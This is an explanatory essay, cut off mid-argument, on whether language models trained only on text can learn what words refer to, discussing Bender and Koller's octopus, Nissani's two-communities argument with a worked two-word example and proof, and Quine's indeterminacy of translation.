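# Can Text Alone Fix What Words Refer To? The Underdetermination of Meaning by Form

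## What does a model trained only on text receive, and what would it need for meaning?

In the philosophy of language, the underdetermination of meaning by form is the thesis that the observable marks of a language, and all the patterns in which people arrange them, leave open what the words are about. Two communities could use the same words, equally often and in the same order, and talk about different things. Philosophers argued over versions of this idea for much of the twentieth century. It became a practical issue once engineers began to build language models, computer systems that learn to write from very large collections of text, because such a system may have nothing else to learn from. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and much of the present debate starts from their paper.

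### Predicting the next word

A language model learns by predicting the next word. Training software gives it the opening of a text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the software compares these probabilities with the word the writer used. (Real systems predict fragments of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Christopher Potts and colleagues, in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), use the example "The sandwich contains peanut", which a model might continue with "butter and jelly". The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit if the model gave "butter" a probability of one half, and about 6.6 bits if it gave one in a hundred. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, then moves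 on to more text.

On average the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in which words really follow that opening. If "butter" comes next nine times in ten, the best possible model gives it 0.9. Training therefore aims at the text distribution, the probability of every string in the language. Guessing one word at a time and knowing the probabilities of whole strings come to the same thing, because

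P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that w₂ comes next after w₁, and the end of a text counts as one more word.

A model trained only on text receives a sample from the text distribution, not the things the words refer to, such as sandwiches. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the same distribution but adds no other kind of evidence. Bender and Koller make this point against people who reply that there must be enough text by now. Their argument applies no matter how much the learner reads.

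A text-only model is a system that has learned only from samples of a text distribution. The leading systems of 2026 do not fit that description. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "large language model" to include systems that process images, computer code and commands to software tools as well as ordinary language. Developers also train such systems on people's ratings of their answers and on tasks whose results a program can check. The text-only model is an idealisation that isolates one source of evidence. To know what pictures or feedback contribute, we first have to know what text could have supplied without them.

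### One sentence, several kinds of meaning

Suppose a father tells his daughter, "The evening star is setting." The *form* of his remark is whatever an observer could record of it, either the sounds or the five written words in order. Its *reference* is the tie between an expression and a thing in the world, and "the evening star" refers to the planet Venus. "The morning star" also refers to Venus, but the two phrases differ in *sense*, the way an expression presents the thing it refers to. The first presents Venus as a bright light in the west after sunset, and the second as a bright light in the east before dawn. A person can understand both phrases without realising that they refer to the same planet. The German logician Gottlob Frege drew this distinction between sense and reference in 1892.

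The sentence also has *truth conditions*, meaning the way things would have to be for it to be true. Here, Venus would have to be sinking towards the horizon at that place and time. Somebody indoors can know these conditions without knowing whether the sentence is true. The father also wants to get across that it is time for bed. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this speaker meaning and contrast it with linguistic meaning, the part that an expression keeps from one context to the next. They take this distinction from the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice.

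Bender and Koller build their definition on the same contrast. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding means getting from e to i. A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s. The listener goes from the words to their conventional meaning, then uses the situation and some guesswork about the speaker to infer the intent. For example, when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the words name Napoleon, but the listener has to work out that a hand should go inside the coat.

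Both relations have one end outside language, and much of the argument depends on this part of the definition. It excludes the view that a word's meaning is its place in a network of inferences, since such a network ties words only to other words. On that view, text might contain a good deal of meaning. Bender and Koller discuss a different candidate for meaning, the semantic dependency graph, which is a diagram of how the words in a sentence relate to one another, such as who does what to whom. They accept that a learner could perhaps extract such diagrams from form alone, but they don't equate the diagrams with meaning because they think this would ignore what people use language for.

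### Distribution and grounding

The case for learning from text rests on the distributional hypothesis, which says that words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put it forward in the 1950s. A reader who comes across "she tuned her oud before the concert" and "the oud has eleven strings" will soon place "oud" near "lute". Experiments support the hypothesis. The psychologist Louise Connell, whose talk is summarised in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), tested several ways of predicting which words people judge to be similar. One of two models built on word distribution always predicted best, ahead of models built on the senses and body parts that people associate with each word. However, one of the two distributional models was also among the worst on every data set, so the way of counting matters.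 Distribution can also show that two words have similar meanings without showing what those meanings are, as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) points out. The reader of the oud sentences learns more than that only because she already knows what "strings" and "concert" mean.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get their meaning from anything except more symbols. He imagined someone learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard for someone learning it as a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, since every definition would lead only to more symbols they didn't understand. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational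 Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes the same problem in a classroom. Students asked what "red" means reply that it is a colour, which gives only its category, or offer wavelengths and hexadecimal codes, which no child needs in order to pick out red things. Harnad proposed connecting elementary symbols to the world through perception. Learned detectors would sort the patterns that objects produce on the senses into categories, and the elementary symbols would name those categories.

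*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad aimed the problem at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would help to solve it. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text receives words where Harnad's networks received images of horses, so it lacks the part of his remedy that connected symbols to what they refer to. In an example from the workshop report that describes Connell's talk, one may infer "is a mammal" from "is a dog", and "is a reptile" from "is a snake". The two inferences have the same form, so their form cannot be what makes "mammal" stand for mammals.

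### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate this worry with a thought experiment. Two fluent English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is hyper-intelligent and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but he starts with no English and can never visit or see the islands. In time he learns to predict how B will answer A. He notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and perhaps treats them as roughly interchangeable. But if he were shown a coconut and some other objects, he still could not say which one the word "coconut" refers to.

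O grows lonely, cuts the cable and begins to answer A in B's place. He manages small talk, which is mainly social and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how B got on. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot build anything. He remembers that B used to answer similar-looking messages about mangos and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but in Bender and Koller's view she has supplied all the meaning herself, because she assumes that whoever writes English to her has something in mind. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to send, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

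Bender and Koller accompany the story with two plainer cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever running a program, and is then asked to execute one. In the second, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a given picture are jumping. Bender and Koller concede that these tests are ridiculous and unfair, and explain that this is because the training data lack the link that each test requires.

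The story contains two claims, that O has not learned how words connect with things and that his replies will sooner or later reveal this. John Searle's older Chinese Room argument did not need the second claim. Searle imagined a man who produces perfect Chinese answers by following rule books, and denied that the man understands any Chinese. Bender and Koller did predict a failure in behaviour, and they supported the prediction with trials of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that gave no sensible advice about the bear and got simple sums wrong. They suggested that such arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. But Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen soon tried similar prompts on GPT-3, the next model in the series, which had also learned by predicting the next word. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable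 advice about bears. Michael makes the fair point that a model could recall park-service advice on bears without being able to handle a new emergency. Still, the claim about O's replies now looks much weaker than the claim that he has not learned how words connect with things such as coconuts, which these trials do not test.

### The first replies

Michael also doubts the step from "meaning is not in the data" to "nobody can learn it from the data". Statisticians routinely infer things that they never observe. Developing a remark by the computer scientist Graham Neubig, he gives the example of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen process moves between states and each state produces visible signs. From the signs alone, a learner can sometimes work out how many states there are, how they follow one another and which signs each tends to produce. The learner must still match its own numbering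 of the states with their real names. Ten states allow 3,628,800 possible matchings, and picking the right one takes about 22 bits of information, very little compared with what the learner has already worked out.

Michael then applies the octopus example to colour. Suppose O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies between light and dark, between warm and cool, and between saturated and washed out, without knowing what any of those six words mean. O then swims to the surface, and A shows him an example of each. He can now use "lavender" correctly for things he sees, though nobody has ever shown him anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land." Bender allowed in discussion that a little contact with the world, combined with the structure in the text, could in principle take a learner a long way.

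If so, the part of meaning that text cannot supply may be small. That nearly settles the matter for an engineer, since a few labelled examples are easy to get, but it settles less about what text alone can do. The small amount of information still missing is what links words to things, and more text does not obviously provide it. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) records a suggestion by Michael and Potts that text might provide some of it through the tests programmers write into their code, which state what an expression should evaluate to. Bender and Koller had already addressed this objection, and said that a learner able to recognise and interpret such tests was partly grounded.

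In 2021, Potts and colleagues distinguished three views of understanding. For an internalist, it means calling up the right mental representations. For a referentialist, it means being in a position to know what would make a sentence true, and for a pragmatist, it means being disposed to use language in the right way. They argue that the octopus story conflates the last two, because it assumes that O's inability to refer must show in his behaviour. They agree that O lacks crucial information, but suggest that if the messages sent along the cable also included digitised pictures, sound and sensor readings from the islands, he might learn which words go with which recordings. He might not get enough recordings, but they see no reason in principle why he couldn't. The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since Potts and colleagues grant that a model with purely linguistic input might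 face a fundamental limit in learning what words refer to, and Bender and Koller grant that data from outside language could help.

### Is there an answer to find?

Evidence can fail to settle a question in two ways. In underdetermination, the evidence fits more than one answer, although one of the answers may be correct. Suppose a photograph shows identical twins on a bench, and someone has written "Anna and Clara" on the back. A stranger can't tell from the photograph which girl is Anna, but their mother would know. In indeterminacy, there is no correct answer to find. If a novelist puts identical twins on a bench and never writes or decides which of them sat on the left, no closer reading will settle it. When A types "coconut" she presumably means coconuts, so O's position looks like the stranger's. Some philosophers have held that reference in general is more like the case of the novel,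 which is a far stronger claim and needs its own argument.

The question "Can a model get meaning from text?" also has at least three parts, which need separate answers because a learner could do well on one and badly on another.

A question about *reference* is a question about words, such as whether "Peano" picks out the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when a system produces it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe a student, Luke, who knows of Peano only from one sentence, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If a word's history can fix its reference in this way, as causal theories hold, a speaker may refer to something he could not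 single out. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore treat whether a model's words refer and whether the model has learned the reference relation as separate questions.

*Emulation* concerns relations among meanings. Merrill and colleagues ask whether a system can build representations that preserve relations such as equivalence, so that it can tell from them when two expressions have the same value. A learner might work out that "the evening star" and "the morning star" stand for the same thing without knowing what that thing is. O, before he surfaces, has already achieved much of emulation, since he has ordered his colour words along their scales.

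*Identification* also requires the learner to work out which things the words refer to. Even if O had every relation among his words right, many things in the world might stand in those relations, and he would still have to choose the ones that A and B are talking about.

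## How can two languages share every word statistic and be about different things?

It is easy to claim that many different things might stand in the relations that a community's words reflect, but harder to show that this could happen with a whole language. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) tries to show it by imagining two communities that share no concepts but produce texts with the same statistics. A language of two words is enough to show how this can happen.

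### Blick and dax

In one town, somebody writes down a word every evening to record the weather, "blick" for a dry day and "dax" for a wet one. In another town, where nobody cares about the weather, somebody keeps a record of a shop with irregular hours and writes "blick" when it has opened that day and "dax" when it has stayed closed. By coincidence, the weather and the shopkeeper follow the same pattern:

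| Word | In the weather town | In the shop town | Probability that the next word is "blick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blick" | dry day | shop open | 0.7 |
| "dax" | wet day | shop closed | 0.6 |

A record can start on any day, and in both towns the first word is "blick" with probability 2/3. (That is the long-run share of "blick" days, since 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 2/3.) If every record covers three days, the probability of "blick blick dax" is

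P(blick) × P(blick | blick) × P(dax | blick) = 2/3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.14.

Neither rain nor shops appear in this calculation, so the result is 0.14 in both towns. Each of the other seven possible records also has the same probability in both towns. "Dax dax dax", for example, has probability 1/3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.053. Longer records only add more factors from the same table. The two languages therefore have exactly the same text distribution.

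Suppose a visitor brings home a thousand records from one of the towns and forgets which town it was. She can use them to estimate the numbers in the table quite accurately and to predict the next word as well as anyone could from the words alone. She still cannot tell whether "dax" means rain.

### Nissani's argument

Nissani's model of a language has four parts. The first is a finite set of concepts, K, which are representations in the head. Nissani has in mind experiments that found nerve cells in the human brain that respond to one concept, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, through more than one sense. Along with K come the relations among the concepts and their connections to the physical world, which together give an agent all it needs to feel that it understands. The model also has a vocabulary, W, with exactly as many words as concepts. A map, L, takes each concept to its word,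 and the inverse map, L⁻¹, takes each word back to its concept. Nissani ignores synonyms and words with several meanings so that L is one-to-one.

The last part is a matrix of probabilities, where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next word is wᵢ given the preceding text cⱼ. That text can be many sentences long, and the matrix also covers the first word of each new sentence, so it contains the text distribution.

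A child who grows up in a community learns all four parts, if imperfectly. An intelligent animal without language would learn only K. A language model gets W from its designers and learns the matrix from text, but on Nissani's account it never receives K or L. The argument then runs as follows, with people and a community of talking ants as the example:

1. The ants live in such a different world that their set of concepts, K′, has no member in common with the human set K.
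2. K has some number N of members, so K′ could have N members too. Each concept has one word, so the two vocabularies are also of equal size.
3. The human matrix exists, so the ants could have one that is approximately equal to it.
4. Communities choose their sounds and letters by convention. The ants might therefore have chosen the same words as people, with each word in the matching place in the matrix.
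5. A model learns the matrix from human text. If someone then asks it what a word means, it cannot tell whether the word stands for a human concept or for a completely different ant concept.

Nissani concludes that the words a language model learns are "totally detached from their concepts", and that the model therefore does not understand its own conversations.

### Why no learner could do better

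The claim that a model cannot distinguish the two worlds is the most secure part of the argument, and it has a short proof. Any learner takes in some data, D, and perhaps some random numbers, R, such as those that set a neural network's starting values. The result of learning is a function of the two, A(D, R). The random numbers do not depend on what the texts are about. If the data also have the same distribution in both worlds, then every possible result is equally probable in both, because nothing else goes into A(D, R).

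If we ask the learner whether its records describe the weather or a shop, it answers "the weather" with some probability *a*, which is the same wherever the records come from. The learner is therefore wrong with probability 1 − *a* if the records come from the weather town, and with probability *a* if they come from the shop town. These two probabilities add up to 1 for every value of *a*, so if the two towns are equally likely to be the source, the learner is wrong half the time on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

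Statisticians can measure how well data distinguish two distributions by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. Krishnamurthy (2017) proves in *Lecture 21*, a set of course notes, that the two error probabilities of the best possible test add up to 1 minus this distance. Any rule for guessing between the towns amounts to choosing a set of outcomes on which to answer "the shop". Its error probabilities add up to 1 minus the amount by which that set is more probable in the shop town than in the weather town. The best rule chooses the set that makes this amount as large as possible, and that maximum is the total variation distance. With equal priors, the best guess is therefore wrong with probability (1 −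 distance)/2. The distance between the two towns is 0, so this probability is one half.

The proof assumes nothing about how the learner works, so it holds for larger networks and for methods that nobody has invented yet. Looking inside the model would not help either. Researchers can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, but those numbers are also determined by D, R and whatever input the researcher types in. The same records and the same random numbers produce the same network in both towns. An inspector who found an activation that rises whenever "blick" is likely could call it a dry-day detector only if she knew which town the records came from. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) studies a different loss, the loss of what a speaker meant on a particular occasion, and the limits it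 describes also hold for any representation of the text, including the activations of a perfect learner with infinite data.

### What the learner already believed

The figure of one half depends on the two towns being equally likely to begin with. Bayes' rule shows what happens otherwise:

P(weather | text) / P(shop | text) = [P(weather) / P(shop)] × [P(text | weather) / P(text | shop)].

For "blick blick dax", the last fraction is 0.14/0.14, or 1, and it is also 1 for every other record. A learner that starts out believing the weather is nine times as likely as the shop still believes this after a million records. If nine sources in ten are weather towns, it will answer "the weather" every time and be wrong only one time in ten. So a learner can be confident and correct about what its texts describe even though its opinion comes entirely from the prior, the probabilities it had before it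 read anything.

A text-only model has no obvious source for such a prior. Its architecture and training method make it favour some patterns of words over others, but the weather and the shop predict the same patterns. To favour one of them, the learner would need a representation of dry days separate from the word "blick", and some reason to connect the two. An animal could get such representations from its senses. Engineers could perhaps build them into a machine, but then its success would depend on the engineers' knowledge of the world. Nissani thinks that current language models evidently contain no such concepts. If so, they have nothing from which to form a prior about weather and shops. The proof doesn't establish that they lack these concepts, however, since it applies equally to learners with rich concepts and to learners with none.

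### Possible rivals and probable ones

The proof assumes that two languages have equal text distributions. Nissani also needs a language like English to share its distribution with another language, and supports this with a maxim the economist Kenneth Boulding used in the 1950s, "what exists, is possible".

The maxim doesn't get that far. The number 2 is even and prime, so an even prime is clearly possible, but it doesn't follow that there could be another one, and in fact there can't. In the same way, the human matrix shows that a community with human concepts can have this matrix. It leaves open whether a community with none of those concepts could have it, because something about the difference in concepts might rule it out. (The maxim is more convincing for the *number* of concepts, since there is no obvious reason why ants couldn't have as many as we do.)

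The example of the two towns doesn't depend on the maxim, because it gives an actual pair of languages with equal distributions. One such pair is enough to refute the claim that text always reveals what it is about. It doesn't show that English text fails to do so, which matters because Nissani's conclusion is about models trained on languages like English.

Matching a whole language would be much harder because many more probabilities would have to agree. The two towns only had to agree on 0.7 and 0.6, since the starting share follows from those. In a language of 10,000 words where the next word depends only on the one before, there are 10,000 × 9,999 probabilities to match, or nearly 100 million. If the next word depends on the previous two, there are about a trillion, and in English it can depend on something several pages back. These counts don't measure how improbable a match is, because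 the probabilities are not independent and different worlds could have similar regularities for similar reasons. Still, we can't judge how easily a whole language could be matched from how easily two words can.

Nissani expects critics to object that the model leaves out grammar, synonyms and words with several meanings, and replies that it would be surprising if such idiosyncrasies were essential to comprehension. This is fair as far as the proof goes, because no learner can tell apart two languages with equal distributions, however complicated they are. But a rival language has to reproduce every extra regularity, so these details affect whether one exists.

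The requirement that the two sets of concepts share no members raises another difficulty. If human and ant texts have equal statistics, the ants must have a word that behaves as "two" does in every sum and every count. It is hard to say what would make the ants' concept anything other than the number two. People who identify a word's meaning with its conceptual role, its place in a network of inferences, can make the same argument about every other word. They would take a perfect match between the matrices as a reason to think that the ants and the humans share their concepts, so they would not grant that Nissani's two communities are possible.

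Nissani could drop this requirement without losing much. If two possible referents for a single word fit the text equally well, the text would not settle what that word refers to. Such a rival interpretation doesn't need ants or another planet either, since philosophers have a method for reinterpreting words within the same world. The number of rival interpretations a real language allows depends on its structure and has to be worked out through mathematics and measurement.

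Nissani accepts that a perfect match may be very improbable and says that only its possibility matters. The possibility is enough to show that text can never *prove* what it is about. But if a learner gives the ants' interpretation one chance in a billion before reading, it will still give it one chance in a billion afterwards, and most people would say that such a learner knows what its words mean. An improbable rival interpretation is a serious problem only for a learner that has no grounds for thinking it improbable, so much depends on whether a text-only model has any useful prior about the world.

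### When the match is only approximate

The proof requires the two matrices to be exactly equal. Nissani requires only approximate equality, because the entries are real numbers, but real numbers can be exactly equal, as the entries for the two towns are.

Suppose the shop opens after a closed day with probability 0.61 instead of 0.60. Someone who knows both figures and has seen what followed "dax" on 100 occasions will still guess the town wrongly about 46 per cent of the time. With about 26,000 occasions, the error falls to 5 per cent. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) give the general rule in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. To distinguish two distributions p and q reliably, a test needs a number of independent samples equal, up to a constant factor, to 1 divided by the Hellinger divergence, Σ(√p(x) − √q(x))². Here the divergence is about 0.0001. If the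 gap were ten times smaller, the test would need about a hundred times as many samples, but enough samples will reveal any fixed difference. Developers train models on trillions of words, so small differences between common phrases would soon be detectable.

There is an exception when somebody has removed part of the data, which Vallinayagam and Jog's paper with Pensia also covers. If an unknown editor may have deleted one observation in a hundred, the difference between 0.60 and 0.61 can become undetectable, however much data the same editor supplies. For example, the editor could remove one "dax" from every hundred observations in the weather town, leaving 60 "blick" and 39 "dax", and one "blick" from every hundred in the shop town, leaving the same counts. Developers filter the text they train on, so this could hide some very small differences, but not larger ones.

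The more important limit is that these tests only work for someone who already knows which distribution belongs to which world. If the visitor finds that "blick" follows "dax" 61 per cent of the time in her unlabelled records, she can conclude that she was in the shop town only if she already knows that 61 per cent is the shop's figure. If she mixed up hundreds of very long records from both towns, she could sort them into a 60 per cent pile and a 61 per cent pile, but she couldn't say which pile was about the weather. She would have the same two piles if the weather had followed the 61 per cent pattern and the shop the 60 per cent pattern.

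*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) describes a similar gap in its model of how people write. An author who lives in, or believes in, a world w produces the text z with probability p(z | w). The training data mix together texts from many such worlds, so that a model learns the average,

p(z) = Σ p(w) p(z | w),

where p(w) is the prior probability of each world. The data do not include w, so the model never directly observes how people write *given* that the world is a certain way.

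Nissani's argument therefore still holds without exact equality, but in a different form. The learner fails because it lacks the label, which can be missing even when no two worlds produce the same text. This also makes the argument vulnerable, because a learner that knew from another source how often dry days follow wet ones could compare that figure with its piles and label them itself.

### From unidentified referents to no understanding

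When a language has a rival with the same text distribution, no learner, however capable, can identify from the text alone what the words refer to. Nissani goes further and says that language models understand nothing. That conclusion requires an assumption that the example of the two towns does not support, either that understanding a word requires the ability to distinguish its concept from every rival, or that a model has no concepts at all.

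A model trained on the weather records has learned a good deal that is true of the weather, such as that a dry day is more likely after a dry day than after a wet one. But the numbers that hold this information would fit the shop just as well. By Nissani's description, understanding involves the relations among concepts as well as the concepts themselves, and the matrix reflects some of those relations. So "totally detached" is too strong. A model could make considerable progress in emulation without achieving identification.

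Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions in this debate partly by whether they credit models with inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions follow from one another, or with referential semantics, which concerns what expressions stand for. The ambiguity between K and K′ is a problem for referential semantics, and would be one for inferential semantics only if inference depended on knowing the referents. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* avoids the word "understanding" altogether because critics often use it to conflate separate complaints about learning from form and about contact with the world.

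Nobody seems to have published a reply to Nissani. Cheng and Cotterell's August 2026 paper compares its results with those of Merrill and colleagues but does not mention Nissani's. Nissani imagines a human and an ant listening to the same language model, each hearing a conversation about its own world, and concludes that the listeners provide all the meaning. An objection that Mandelkern and Linzen raised in 2023 applies here. They argued that a model's training data are more than bare strings, because each string has a history that connects it to particular things. People wrote the weather records because it had rained or stayed dry, not because of anything that happened to an ant or a shopkeeper.

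Nissani doesn't discuss this possibility, and the proof can't exclude it, because the proof concerns what a learner can find out from its data. The history of the data may settle what the words refer to even if the learner can't discover what they refer to. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model trained in the weather town uses "dax" for wet days and one trained in the shop town uses it for days when the shop is closed, even if the two models are identical.

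## What does Quine's indeterminacy of translation show?

The visitor who brought home a thousand weather records could have learned what "dax" meant by staying in the town for a week and watching the weather. In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) asked what would remain undetermined even for someone who could observe what speakers were talking about. He imagined a linguist living among people whose language no outsider has ever studied, with no interpreter and no related language to draw on. She sees what the speakers see and can ask them as many questions as she likes. Quine called her task *radical translation*.

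His thesis has two parts, which *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) states separately. The first is that the linguist could construct several conflicting translations, all compatible with everything anyone could observe. The second is that no fact makes one of them correct. Several of the objections to Quine amount to accepting the first part and rejecting the second.

### Asking for yes and no

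A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist notes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess, but she can't test it well just by listening. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People volunteer only one sentence at a time, so she has to ask to find out whether someone who said the third would also have agreed to the first.

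To do that she must recognise yes and no, and gestures are a poor guide because they differ between peoples. Suppose people answer her questions with "Evet" and "Yok". She can repeat their own remarks back to them, and if they usually respond with "Evet", it probably means yes. She can also answer their remarks with each word in turn, and the one they take more calmly is more likely to mean yes. These tests give her a working hypothesis, which she can drop if all the work that follows goes badly.

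She now asks "Gavagai?" in many situations. Quine describes the results in terms of stimulations, the patterns of light, sound and so on that reach a speaker's senses over a short period. He doesn't describe them in terms of rabbits, because a good enough fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one. For each speaker, a sentence S has an *affirmative stimulus meaning*, which is the set of stimulations that would bring that speaker to accept it. A stimulation s is in this set if there is another stimulation s′ such that

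1. after s′, the speaker would dissent from S, and
2. after s, when asked again, the speaker would assent to S.

The negative stimulus meaning has the same definition with "assent" and "dissent" swapped, and the *stimulus meaning* of S is the pair of affirmative and negative stimulus meanings. The definition requires a change of answer because people assent to some sentences whatever is in front of them. For example, a man who believes his neighbour is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day when asked whether he is, so a passing rabbit does not prompt his assent.

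"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the same stimulations prompt assent to both and the same stimulations prompt dissent from both. The linguist can only be wrong about this in the way that anyone generalising from samples can be. She can identify some logical words by the same method. An expression works like "not" if adding it to a short sentence that people accept produces one they reject, and adding it to one they reject produces one they accept. It works like "and" if people accept the compound exactly when they accept both halves.

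### What is a gavagai?

So far the linguist has translated whole sentences. To translate the *word* "gavagai", she must say which things it is true of. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage (a brief slice of the rabbit's life), undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear still on the rabbit), a portion of the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, and an instance of the abstract property of rabbithood. "Gavagai" might be a word for any of these. Whatever prompts people to accept "There's a rabbit" should also prompt them to accept "There's a rabbit stage", so the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning. Pointing doesn't help, since nobody can point at a rabbit without also pointing at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part.

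The natural remedy is to ask about identity. The linguist points to a rabbit beside a tree, follows it to a stream, points again and asks whether this is the same gavagai as before. But she can only ask this once she has decided which local expression means "is the same as". Suppose the expression she uses is "plim", and the answer is yes. There are at least two ways to translate the exchange:

| | "gavagai" | "plim" | The question she asked |
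|---|---|---|---|
| First manual | rabbit | is the same as | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? |
| Second manual | rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | Is this rabbit stage a stage of the same animal as that one? |

"Yes" is the correct answer to both questions. The man's reply therefore supports whichever manual of translation is used to interpret it, and Quine expects that further adjustments to the translation of other expressions could preserve this result indefinitely.

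Quine calls the linguist's decisions about such words *analytical hypotheses*. She cuts the sentences she has heard into short recurring pieces, pairs the pieces with English words, and adds rules for plurals, pronouns and the like. The result gives an English translation for each of the language's infinitely many sentences. She can check the translations of sentences that have a stimulus meaning, and she can check the logical words, but most sentences can't be tested in either way. In practice she would choose "rabbit", on the principle that short words usually stand for conspicuous whole things. Quine accepts this principle as a working habit and objects only to treating it as a law about how people speak.

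Even if she became bilingual, that would not settle the matter. She would have her own way of pairing sentences across the two languages, but Quine thinks a second bilingual could pair them in a conflicting way while speaking each language exactly as she does.

Quine also gave an example from a real language in "Ontological Relativity" in 1968. Japanese speakers counting oxen use a numeral, a noun and a third word called a classifier, which depends on the kind of thing counted. A translator can treat the classifier as part of the numeral, making a form of "five" suited to animals, and translate the noun as "ox". The translator can also treat the noun as a mass term like "cattle" and translate the classifier as "head of". The whole phrase comes out as "five oxen" or "five head of cattle", and a farmer would find no difference between them. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy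 of Translation*, calls this a clear case in which the reference of a term is open although the translation of the sentence is not.

### Replacing every body by the rest of the universe

The rabbit-stage translation might not extend to an entire language. Quine's later argument avoids this problem by reinterpreting all the words at once. A *proxy function*, f, assigns every object another object as its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. Each name then refers to the proxy of the object it used to name, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the objects it used to be true of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that, for physical bodies, Quine suggested using the space-time complement, which is everything in space and time except the body.

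Kemp (2017), in *Is Everything a Set?*, uses the sentence "Spot is spotted". Under the new interpretation, "Spot" refers to f(Spot), the whole universe apart from one dog. The predicate "is spotted" is true of a thing y if and only if y = f(x) for some spotted x. The sentence is therefore true if and only if

f(Spot) = f(x) for some spotted x.

No two objects share a proxy, so x can only be Spot. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true exactly when Spot is spotted, as before. "Is spotted" has changed its meaning along with "Spot", so the sentence doesn't mean that the rest of the universe has spots. The two changes cancel out, but they would not if f gave Spot and a plain brown dog called Rex the same proxy, because "Rex is spotted" would then become true.

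The method extends to the rest of the language. "Spot chased Rex" is now about the two dogs' proxies, and "chased" holds between them if and only if the first dog chased the second. "Some dog is spotted" now means that some proxy of a dog is also the proxy of a spotted thing, which is true only if there is a spotted dog. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and every valid inference remains valid. Hilary Putnam proved a similar result using permutations.

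Proxy functions also make it much easier to find a rival to a whole language. Nissani's ants had to match the word statistics of human texts by coincidence, but a proxy function leaves English texts unchanged, so their distribution automatically stays the same.

However, the two kinds of rival differ in whether they change what would make the record true. On a wet day when the shop is open, the record "dax" is true if it is about the weather and false if it is about the shop. The visitor who can't choose between these readings therefore doesn't know what would make the record true. Under a proxy interpretation, the same circumstances make the record true, and only the references of the individual words change. Quine's linguist could rule out the shop reading on a wet day when the shop was open, but she would still have no way to rule out the proxies.

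Quine's problem remains even after a learner solves the problem about text, so a text-only learner faces both. His argument therefore can't show that language models are worse off than people, since it applies equally to a speaker who has spent a lifetime among rabbits. A learner could also find out from pictures that "dax" goes with rain without making any progress on Quine's question.

### A trivial proof and a conjecture

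Quine came to think that arguments of this kind are a "trivial proof" that reference is indeterminate. He was more cautious about a second claim, that whole sentences have rival translations that differ in overall meaning, so that one might even be true and the other false. By 1986 he was calling this claim a "conjecture", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The rabbit example doesn't support the claim about sentences, as Quine himself complained in 1970. "There's a rabbit" and "There's a rabbit stage" are interchangeable as translations of "Gavagai", because exactly the same situations prompt people to accept them. His argument about sentences starts from physics instead:

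1. Two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still agree about every possible observation.
2. A linguist translating a foreign physicist can match up the sentences that report observations. She justifies the rest of her translation by the fact that those sentences come out right.
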